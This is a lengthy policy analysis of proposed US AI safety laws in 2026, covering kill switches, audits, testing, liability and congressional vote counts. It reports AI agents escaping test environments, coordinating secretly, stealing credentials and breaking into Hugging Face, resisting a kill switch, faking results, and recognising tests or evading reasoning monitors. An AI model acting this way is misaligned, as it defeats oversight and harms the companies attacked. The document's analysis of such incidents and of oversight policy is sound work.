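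Paul's question is a good objection to a loosely worded bill, but a weaker one to a bill that covers only frontier models, which few companies make. Many of the facts he wants are in those companies' records. A study committee could ask for them once, whereas a reporting law would require the companies to keep providing them. Congress could pass the reporting and testing duties immediately and wait a year before adding binding standards. Paul would get much of his evidence that way, but Schatz would have to do without the mandatory standards he cares about most.

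Mike Johnson, the House speaker, argued that Congress needed more time to get the policy right, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He thought legislatures tend to respond to problems with red tape. After the White House meeting, he promised further deliberation but did not commit to legislation. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had a more specific plan for using the time, which makes a delay easier to defend. He told Roll Call that lawmakers should find out which rules the industry thought it could work under, and perhaps create a certification like those for quality management.

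The best reason to wait is that Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. In 1986 it gave weaker privacy protection to emails that had sat on a provider's server for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, and lawmakers assumed that people had abandoned messages they left there that long. By the 2010s, people routinely kept years of email online. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant for old emails as well as new ones, but the bill died in the Senate.

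An AI law written in 2026 could easily contain a similar mistake. Warner's September bill lowers that risk by letting a board update the standards, but Cruz objected to giving the board so much power. A senator who opposes both fixed rules and giving officials the power to change them is opposing most kinds of regulation.

### The race with China

Johnson also warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. But another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted a special session on AI.

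Warner has used the China argument himself. In March he called a proposed moratorium on new data centres "idiocy" and said it would only mean that China moved faster, according to Latin Times' *Democratic Sen. Takes Aim At Bill To Pause Building Of Data Centers* (2026). So he and Johnson agree that slowing American companies could help China, but they disagree about how much safety rules would slow them. The China argument is much stronger against the moratorium than against Warner's bill. The moratorium could have delayed construction for years, while the bill would give the government 45 days with a new model, which would not necessarily delay its release.

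China is also planning AI rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Johnson's warning, made seven weeks earlier, is most persuasive if America would be regulating alone, but the Chinese government evidently believes it can regulate AI and still compete.

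The announcement leaves the matter open because the plan is not yet law. China could write strict rules but enforce them loosely or exempt its military, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. American rules might also cost companies more than Chinese rules would. Even with safety laws, the two countries could still race each other. Warner told Reuters in September that the United States should work with China and other countries on AI safety, which would require an agreement between governments as well as laws at home.

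### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. Refiners began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Some public health experts objected at once but could not prove that the small amounts in exhaust were dangerous. By the time researchers showed how badly lead affected children, carmakers and refiners had spent decades designing engines and fuel that depended on it. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s but did not ban it completely for road vehicles until 1996.

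Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so a law passed now would apply to only a few companies. But businesses are already giving AI agents ordinary work, and the agents will become harder to remove every year.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they had chosen wrongly, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Congress could follow this advice by passing a law that expires after a few years unless members vote to renew it. The same advice applies to anyone who uses AI. Before a city lets AI agents run its water system, it should make sure its staff could still run the system without them.

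### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation can help show what the two sides disagree about. Its figures are all invented, because nobody has reliable ones.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an AI disaster in the next year, which would do $1 trillion of damage, and that safety rules would prevent a quarter of such disasters. Having the rules in force for that year would avoid an average of $5 billion in damage (25 percent of 2 percent of $1 trillion). Suppose also that the rules would cost $2 billion a year in staff, testing and delayed products, and that a year of study would let Congress write a law worth $1 billion more. Waiting a year would then gain $3 billion (the $2 billion saved plus the $1 billion improvement) but allow an average of $5 billion in extra damage, so under these assumptions Congress should act now.

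Each of these inputs can reverse the answer by itself:

| Input | Invented value | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in a year | 2% | below 1.2% |
| Share of disasters that rules prevent | 25% | below 15% |
| Damage from a disaster | $1 trillion | below $600 billion |
| Yearly cost of the rules | $2 billion | above $4 billion |
| Value of a year's learning | $1 billion | above $3 billion |

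Smaller errors can together produce the same result. If the chance of disaster is 1.5 percent and the rules would prevent 20 percent of disasters, acting and waiting turn out exactly equally good.

The public backlash Warner describes would add to the damage from a disaster. If it also destroyed $500 billion worth of useful AI, the benefit of the rules would rise from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. Johnson's worry about China concerns the cost of the rules. If the rules also caused American companies to lose $3 billion a year in business to Chinese rivals, waiting would be better by $1 billion.

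The fear of extinction is a reason to want effective rules, but it cannot show that any particular bill would be effective. People who fear extinction would put the damage so high that even a tiny chance of disaster outweighs any plausible cost of regulation. That argument supports legislation only if the rules reduce the danger. Bad rules could increase it, for example by keeping a company's safety staff so busy with paperwork that they miss a real threat. In that case, the worse the possible disaster, the stronger the case against those rules.

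The value of waiting also depends on how Congress writes the law. Congress will learn about AI over the next year whether or not it passes one, and it would probably learn more with incident reports coming in. Waiting a year to learn more is useful only if an early law would be hard to fix, as the 1986 email law was. That would be much less of a problem for a law with an expiry date.

If the chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one during a five-year delay is almost 10 percent. The two months without a disaster after Cruz blocked the bill are very weak evidence that waiting is safe, because at that rate more than 99 percent of two-month periods would pass without one.

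### Two drug laws that followed disasters

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety, and no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

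Reformers began trying to replace the weak 1906 drug law in 1933. They succeeded in June 1938, when President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

This is close to what Schatz fears, a safety law that stalls for years until people die. But the earlier versions of the bill did not include the safety check for new drugs, so passing it in 1936 might not have saved anyone. Congress added the check because the deaths showed lawmakers that it was needed.

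The new rule, which Congress had passed after one disaster, greatly reduced the harm from the next one in the United States. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around the world. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to clear it for the American market because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States, most of them born to women who had received samples the manufacturer gave to doctors.

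The near miss led to another law in October 1962. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling them, rather than just wait 60 days. Requiring proof that drugs worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since it was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices. His bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story broke, and then Congress passed a version of it. This is a good reason to work out an AI bill before a disaster, even if the votes to pass it only come afterwards.

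The 1962 law may also have held back new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that it had cut their number by more than half. The law was probably not the only cause, because the decline had begun before 1962 and other countries had one too. Even by Peltzman's figures, the public's alarm slowed a useful industry without stopping it, a milder backlash than Germany's against nuclear power.

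Drug makers, like AI developers, know far more about their products than the people those products might hurt, and can test them before selling them. But researchers have better-established ways to measure harm from drugs than from AI models. Drugs also harm people only after they take them, whereas some of the summer's AI agents broke into other companies' computers before their makers had released them. In 1937, FDA inspectors could track down nearly all of the unused elixir, but nobody can recover every copy of a published AI model. Most importantly, people can learn from a first disaster only if it leaves them able to do so. The drug disasters did, and an AI-driven attack on a banking system might, but human extinction would not.

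### Gene-splicing rules that came before any accident

Biologists took the opposite approach in the 1970s. They had learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining genes from different organisms, and some worried that a laboratory microbe carrying cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics might escape. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss how to resume the work safely.

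The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976, although nobody had been hurt. The guidelines banned the most worrying experiments and required stronger containment for riskier work. Tests and experience then suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. The NIH began relaxing the rules within three years and had lifted most of them by the early 1980s. The early caution did not cripple the industry, which began selling the first medicine made with the technique, human insulin produced by bacteria, in 1982.

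This is the best historical argument against Paul's demand for facts first, because scientists gathered the facts while the rules were in force. It is weaker support for the new law Schatz wants, because Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none of them. If Congress had written the 1976 restrictions into law, the NIH would have needed another vote to relax them. The episode favours early rules that an agency can easily change, which is closer to Warner's proposed board than to a detailed law.

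Supporters of self-regulation can also point out that the scientists called for the pause themselves. But the NIH could cut off funding to a laboratory that broke its guidelines, and no agency has similar power over Anthropic or OpenAI. Private companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily, but in the 1970s few of them were doing this work and they had far less money at stake than AI companies do now.

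Years of gene splicing passed without the feared accident, whereas AI agents broke into real companies within months of getting internet access that nobody had intended them to have. Biologists could also relax partly because they worked with the same familiar bacteria from year to year. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a safe year with one model is much weaker evidence that its successor will be safe.

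## Would such rules keep humans in control of AI?

Such rules would help keep humans in control of AI, but they could not guarantee it. The AI Risk Management and Security Act would give the public more control over AI companies but would do less to help those companies control their own models. Even if Congress required a company to monitor its agents, the monitors could still miss some problems.

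### Four kinds of control

The phrase "humans in control" can refer to at least four different powers:

- Somebody can keep a dangerous model from being released.
- Somebody can shut down a system that is already running.
- People learn of failures soon enough to correct them.
- The public, through its elected officials, decides how much risk companies may take.

A country can have one of these without the others. In early July OpenAI could have shut down its agents, but its security staff did not know what the agents were doing. In June the Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken off the market within hours, although no public rule defined when it could do that.

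The bill would strengthen human control most by letting the public set limits on AI through a government board, whose safety standards companies would have to follow. Its incident reports would also help people learn of failures. The bill is weaker on release, since Roll Call describes a right to examine a model 45 days beforehand but no right to block it. Roll Call also doesn't mention any requirement that systems can be shut down, although the board might be able to write a standard requiring it.

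### What would the bill have changed in July?

The 45-day rule would not have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because the model had no release date. If the bill had helped, it would have been through its standards, safety plans and incident reports.

A standard requiring monitors on hacking tests might have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI thinks its current monitors would have sent an alert more than a day earlier. That is long enough to stop a test if someone reads the alert and has the authority to act on it.

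But the board would not have been watching, so it could not have penalised OpenAI for leaving its monitors off until it found out, which might not have happened until the company reported the break-in. Before then, the standard would have worked only if OpenAI chose to obey it. The standard could still have helped, because a warning that the company is breaking federal law is harder to ignore than the internal safety warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed.

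A safety plan would have helped only if it covered the company's own experiments as well as its public products.

### A duty to have an off switch

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop their advanced systems, for example by cutting off users. Henrys writes in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the Department of Homeland Security could also step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

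In July the department would not have known which company to call. The attackers were active from 9 to 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI did not identify them as its own agents until 19 July. An order to shut them down that day would have come almost a week too late to protect Hugging Face.

The duty to maintain a working switch would be more useful than the power to order its use. During the summer's incidents, operators could generally stop their agents once they understood what was happening. Later, however, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop another agent that had reached the internet from a training environment, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). In one later case, an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and staff had to intervene manually, according to Tom's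 Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

In November OpenAI announced a better switch, called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and the machines running the model check with a central service before continuing the job. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped it, the machines do not continue it. Jobs stop at most 35 seconds after the instruction, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

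Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the attackers over those five days, or more than two a minute. At that rate, the agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds and more than 360 in two and a half hours. So a faster switch reduces the damage, but it would have done little to shorten the 54 days OpenAI took to recognise the problem.

OpenAI built Control Room without a law requiring it. Congress could require every frontier developer to have something similar and to test it regularly.

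A model that customers are using is much harder to switch off. A shutdown could interrupt critical services, and it is not obvious whether the AI company or its customer should decide, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that helps businesses track their AI agents, compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally.

A kill switch can also be dangerous. When Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's kill-switch bill in the Senate, he asked about prescription software. If a hospital relies on such software to catch harmful drug combinations, turning it off without warning could hurt patients. A good shutdown law would require critical users to have a backup.

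Data scientist Rumman Chowdhury raises a more basic objection in Zee News' *AI goes rogue?*, arguing that talk of a "big off switch" lets the industry avoid the structural problem of companies giving agents tools and credentials they do not need. Her criticism is fair to apply to the British tests, in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. It fits the Hugging Face break-in less well. Those agents found their own way online and stole credentials, so OpenAI needed stronger barriers as well as stricter permissions.

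### Audits and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover developers' internal use of models as well as what they release. The largest developers would have to hire an outside assessor that the government had licensed and found to be independent of the industry. The assessor would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

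OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for 60 days when they broke into Hugging Face. An assessor who checked once every six months would have had about a one-in-three chance of checking in that time. The bill calls for ongoing assessment, which should give a diligent assessor a better chance of noticing such activity, but only if they examine internal tests closely.

The bill's incident reports might have revealed the problem sooner. A developer would have to report a loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt, within 72 hours of having enough facts for "a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If the signs that an OpenAI team saw in late May were enough, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the break-in. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that a few agents wandering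 online did not qualify.

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A temporary order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, but it could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary replaced it with a 90-day order. The secretary could renew the 90-day order repeatedly, with a new finding each time. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

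Hugging Face's losses were far below $1 billion. Because the bill refers to risk, the secretary would not have had to wait for a disaster, but would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse. The Frontier Act would therefore probably have given the government earlier information in July, but no clear right to intervene.

The bill might not have covered the research model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

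Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill with the same thresholds for deaths and damage. That bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a release. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than a week, and a court might need longer just to hear the evidence. The Frontier Act handles this better by letting the government act first and explain itself soon afterwards.

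Both designs would also make the Commerce Department the only part of the government able to stop a model on these grounds. If the commerce secretary agreed with President Trump that the danger was a "hoax", no other official could step in.

### Federal testing

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put mandatory testing in the Energy Department. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

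The Energy Department is a sensible choice because the national laboratories it runs to maintain America's nuclear weapons have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and many staff with security clearances. Maria Cantwell also wants the laboratories involved, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

But an ordinary test might not have revealed what went wrong in July. OpenAI already knew that its research model could hack, because it was measuring that ability. OpenAI did not expect the agents to organise themselves. According to TechSpot, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files through the unauthorised board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. A government tester who ran one agent at a time would have seen none of this cooperation. The tester would also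 have needed access long before any release.

Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, comes closer to dealing with that problem. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for several dangers, including agents that escape from secure test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released a model. Developers would also have to report any loss of control over their agents and give investigators access after a serious incident, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

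Continuous testing could have included OpenAI's research model in May or June if the rules had covered models still in training. But Congress would still have to turn Cantwell's published framework into a law with penalties and a budget.

Investigators need access because an incident report contains only what the company knows and chooses to explain. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents,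 with the right to run the models and study their training data. Warner's bill would be much stronger if it gave investigators similar powers.

Cantwell also wants human oversight of AI in hiring, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions that AI has influenced. This would help with Schatz's complaint about insurers that use AI to reject claims. A person can review a rejected claim because the insurer can wait a day for the answer, but it is much harder to review the work of hundreds of AI agents running through the night.

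### Making companies pay for damage

Hawley would also rely on the courts. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers.

Under this approach, the government does not need to know in advance which precautions are best, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find out. Liability would also have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not the model was due for release.

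Existing law might let Hugging Face recover some of its costs. To win a negligence case, it would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognised loss. The missing monitors would be useful evidence. Experts at a discussion covered by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explained that in a product liability case, a court would first have to accept that the AI system was a product. That could be difficult for a research model that OpenAI had never sold. A new law could avoid this problem by making developers liable for damage their agents do during testing.

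On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The group is not seeking money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit", Liu reported. Even if the group wins such an order, OpenAI would still have to work out how to make its agents comply.

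Liability works only when victims know who harmed them. At least two of the organisations Claude broke into had not noticed the break-in, so they could not have sued. Hawley's plan would therefore need a duty to tell victims.

A disaster could also cost more than the company responsible could pay. The panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and share the cost of a very large accident. Insurers might charge careless AI companies more, but they would be guessing at premiums at first because they have no record of large AI disasters.

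### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban companies from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN, a summary of their bill defines it as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or are powerful enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Sanders has proposed prison terms of up to 20 years, Tom's Hardware reported.

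A ban would give elected officials the final say over what companies build. It would also mean that nobody has to supervise a superintelligent system, which might be beyond anyone's ability. But the definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply in court. AI models already outperform leading experts at some tasks and make elementary mistakes at others, so a judge would have to decide which abilities count.

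The definition probably would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which did not need to match humans at everything to hack a company. But Sanders and Casar also proposed a temporary pause on advanced AI development. If such a pause had been in force in May, it might have prevented the training run in which the agents first got online. None of the rival designs would have done that. A pause would also have had a serious downside, since it would delay models that might help with medicine or find security flaws before criminals do.

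*Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, a Common Dreams essay responding to the two lawmakers, recommends rules based on an agent's powers instead of its intelligence. An agent that summarises memos would face few requirements. One that can run code, spend money or log in to important systems would need tighter limits, including human approval for its most consequential actions. Regulators can check permissions more easily than they can measure intelligence. But OpenAI had not given its agents permission to use the internet, so rules about permissions would also have to require companies to test whether their barriers work.

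### Watching agents that work faster than people

All of these designs assume that someone can tell what an AI system is doing. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified at the September hearing. Hawley chaired it, and the senior Democrat was Andy Kim, a sponsor of the September bill. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He told the senators that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days. Krishnan reported that agents work so fast, and in such numbers, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

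In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need nearly 15 weeks of full-time work to review them all.

Automatic monitors can read everything, but people still have to check their alerts. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins and found four cases. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would give staff 48,100 false alarms to review. They could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it might miss one of the four cases.

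Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research nonprofit, expects human supervision to become even harder. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave AI companies about a 50 percent chance of automating their own research by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on explanations written by AI systems. His date is a guess, but people have already begun to depend on AI in this way. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the log when it investigated the July break-in.

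People can keep a good deal of control over AI without watching every action. A bank, for example, sets spending limits on cards, uses software to flag suspicious payments and has staff review some of them. An AI company can likewise decide beforehand which systems its agents may reach, require a person's approval for a few dangerous actions and check a random sample of the rest. The proposed board could require such precautions. They contain mistakes reasonably well, but they depend heavily on how well the monitors and the barriers around the agents work.

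Those barriers are not secure either. AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment, and researchers think better security alone will not solve the problem, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Companies also need models that do not try to get out, and a standard cannot produce such models simply by requiring them.

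### Models that recognise a test

Testing an AI model before release is useful only if the model behaves much the same way afterwards. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers had programmed their cars to behave differently during tests, but an AI model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its system card, or safety report, recorded more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A good result is harder to trust when a model recognises the test, although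 this doesn't prove that the model is hiding something.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, studies what he calls scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals. Hobbhahn (2026) warned in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that the tools for detecting such models are getting worse. Some of the summer's agents were easy to catch because they discussed their plans openly in writing, but future agents may not do so.

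A model that mistakes a real situation for a test is also dangerous, because it may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

Testers can make tests more realistic, but they cannot reproduce every situation in which a model will be used. As tests become less reliable, the bill's incident reports become more important, because they describe what models did outside planned tests. The board could compare each report with its own earlier test results to see which tests had missed the problem.

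### Who would do the testing?

The Commerce Department already has a small AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Britain had started its own effort in 2023 with £100 million. Under the Frontier Act, a developer counts as "very large" only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. That averages more than 300 times the American institute's 2024 budget each year.

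Examining a model costs far less than building one, so government testers do not need to match that spending. But they need enough computing power to run hundreds of agents together to catch the kind of cooperation that OpenAI missed. They also need experts who could earn much more at AI companies. Without enough of either, the board might spend its 45 days repeating tests the company had already done.

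The Frontier Act would create a new under secretary to oversee the industry without setting a budget for the job, and the fees it would charge developers would cover only a registry. Congress could also charge developers for testing. Drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines since 1992. Such fees bring in money reliably, but an agency that depends on them may become too eager to please the companies that pay.

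More testing would also create new risks. The British institute's own agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet while it was trying to measure what frontier models could do. A federal board that ran hundreds of agents with their safeguards off could cause a similar incident, so it should have to follow the same containment rules as the companies.

### When do imperfect checks help?

Supporters of the bill can reasonably reply that an imperfect check can still reduce risk. Whether several weak checks add up to a strong one depends on why they fail.

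Suppose a company's monitor misses 40 percent of dangerous behaviour and a government test misses 50 percent. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, only 20 percent gets past both. But if the test misses everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing, and 40 percent still gets through. That could happen if both relied on the model's written reasoning and the model stopped writing down its plans. The board should therefore prefer checks that work in different ways. Cutting off an agent's internet access, for example, does not depend on understanding what the agent is thinking.

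The checks must also not encourage people to take bigger risks. If testing halves a model's chance of causing an accident in each job, but the company responds by giving it twice as many dangerous jobs, the public is no safer. A government examination could have this effect if customers treated it as a seal of approval. To discourage that, the board could publish what it had not been able to test.

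How reliable the checks need to be also depends on the kind of disaster people fear. If they stopped 80 of every 100 attacks by AI agents on banks and hospitals, they would be a great success, and investigators could learn from the other 20. But a 20 percent chance of missing a threat to human survival would be intolerable. People who share Warner's fears can therefore support his bill as it stands. Those who take the insiders' warnings of extinction literally have reason to support it too, but they would also want companies to stop building more powerful models until the checks are much better, which the bill would not require.

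## Could the Congress that meets in January 2027 pass such a law?

Congress could pass an AI safety law in 2027, but the law would almost certainly need President Trump's signature. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, so John Thune will no longer decide what reaches the Senate floor, and Ted Cruz will no longer run the Commerce Committee. Democrats will still need a few Republican votes to get a bill through the Senate, and many more to override a veto.

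### Counting the votes

Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans and will hold 56, counting two independents who sit with them, according to The Arab American News' *Michigan Dems back Van Hollen as Schumer retains Senate leadership* (2026). They have 260 of 435 House seats, their most since 1993, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026) reported that the 260th came from a Minnesota recount that state officials are due to certify on 8 December. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, with Republicans favoured in both.

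| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Senators can block a bill with a *filibuster*, which means refusing to let debate end. To overcome one, Democrats would need the votes of one in 11 Republican senators. To override a veto, they would need the votes of one in four Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans.

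Absences could make an override easier, because it takes two-thirds of the senators voting, while ending debate takes 60 votes however many turn up. If six Republican senators stayed away, an override would take 63 votes, and Democrats would need seven Republicans instead of 11. A Republican who liked the bill but feared Trump could help by missing the vote.

All these sums assume that Democrats vote together, but four of them broke with their party on the data centre bill in September. If four did so on an AI safety bill, the party would need eight Republican votes just to end debate.

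Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. Smith and Worcester reported that Chuck Schumer, the incoming majority leader, said his party would act without Republicans if necessary, partly through *reconciliation*. This process lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, which would probably rule out safety standards and model testing. Schatz's proposed tax on AI companies would fit these rules much better, though Trump could veto that too.

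Overrides are rare. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill.

### A new start for the bill, and a new post for Schatz

The AI Risk Management and Security Act, like every other pending bill, will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January unless it becomes law first. In theory there is still time to pass it, but on 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill or whether that bill should override state laws.

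Warner, Schatz and Kim can introduce the same text again in January. The bill would get a new number and restart the legislative process, but they would lose little progress because it had got no further than Warner's failed request. They could also expand it to cover models that companies never release.

As majority whip, Schatz will be responsible for counting votes. He appears to have said little in public about AI since the October interview. In his statement after the leadership election, he talked about giving Hawaiʻi a stronger voice in the Senate, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Schatz becomes the 2nd highest ranking Democrat in the US Senate* (2026). He may well still want the bill, but he has not publicly linked it to his new post.

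He would know where to start looking for four Republicans, though finding 11 would be much harder. Josh Hawley has a bill requiring government tests, John Kennedy has one requiring a kill switch, and John Curtis worked with Schatz on labelling. Cruz spent September negotiating a bill of his own. Each man wanted something different, so they do not amount to four votes for Warner's bill, but their interests give a whip something to bargain with.

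### Who should write the law?

Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. A chamber sets up a *select committee* for a particular subject, and a *joint committee* has members from both chambers.

Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders on 9 September for a bipartisan select committee, to begin with the new Congress. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 24 September, the day Warner's bill came out. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports him saying that AI cuts across the work of many committees, including those for energy, communications and financial markets, and "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". He argued that informal working groups had taught senators about AI but could not build lasting expertise or sustain oversight.

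The existing bills support his point. Warner's bill would put testing in the Commerce Department, while Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's would put it in the Energy Department. A different Senate committee handles each department.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado then brought the idea into the contest for Senate leader. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggesting a select committee with real power and resources. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

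Van Hollen replied on 22 November that he would pursue basic safety legislation within his first 100 days as leader, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). The legislation would require independent evaluations and clarify when companies are liable for risks from models they develop but never release. He preferred a joint committee, and he also backed a rule change that would bring bipartisan bills to the floor faster after committee approval but require a two-thirds Senate vote to pass them. That threshold is high, but a bill that met it would have enough Senate votes to override a veto.

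Other senators were less enthusiastic. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reported. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labour committee, cared more about making AI a priority than about which committee handled it. In the House, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

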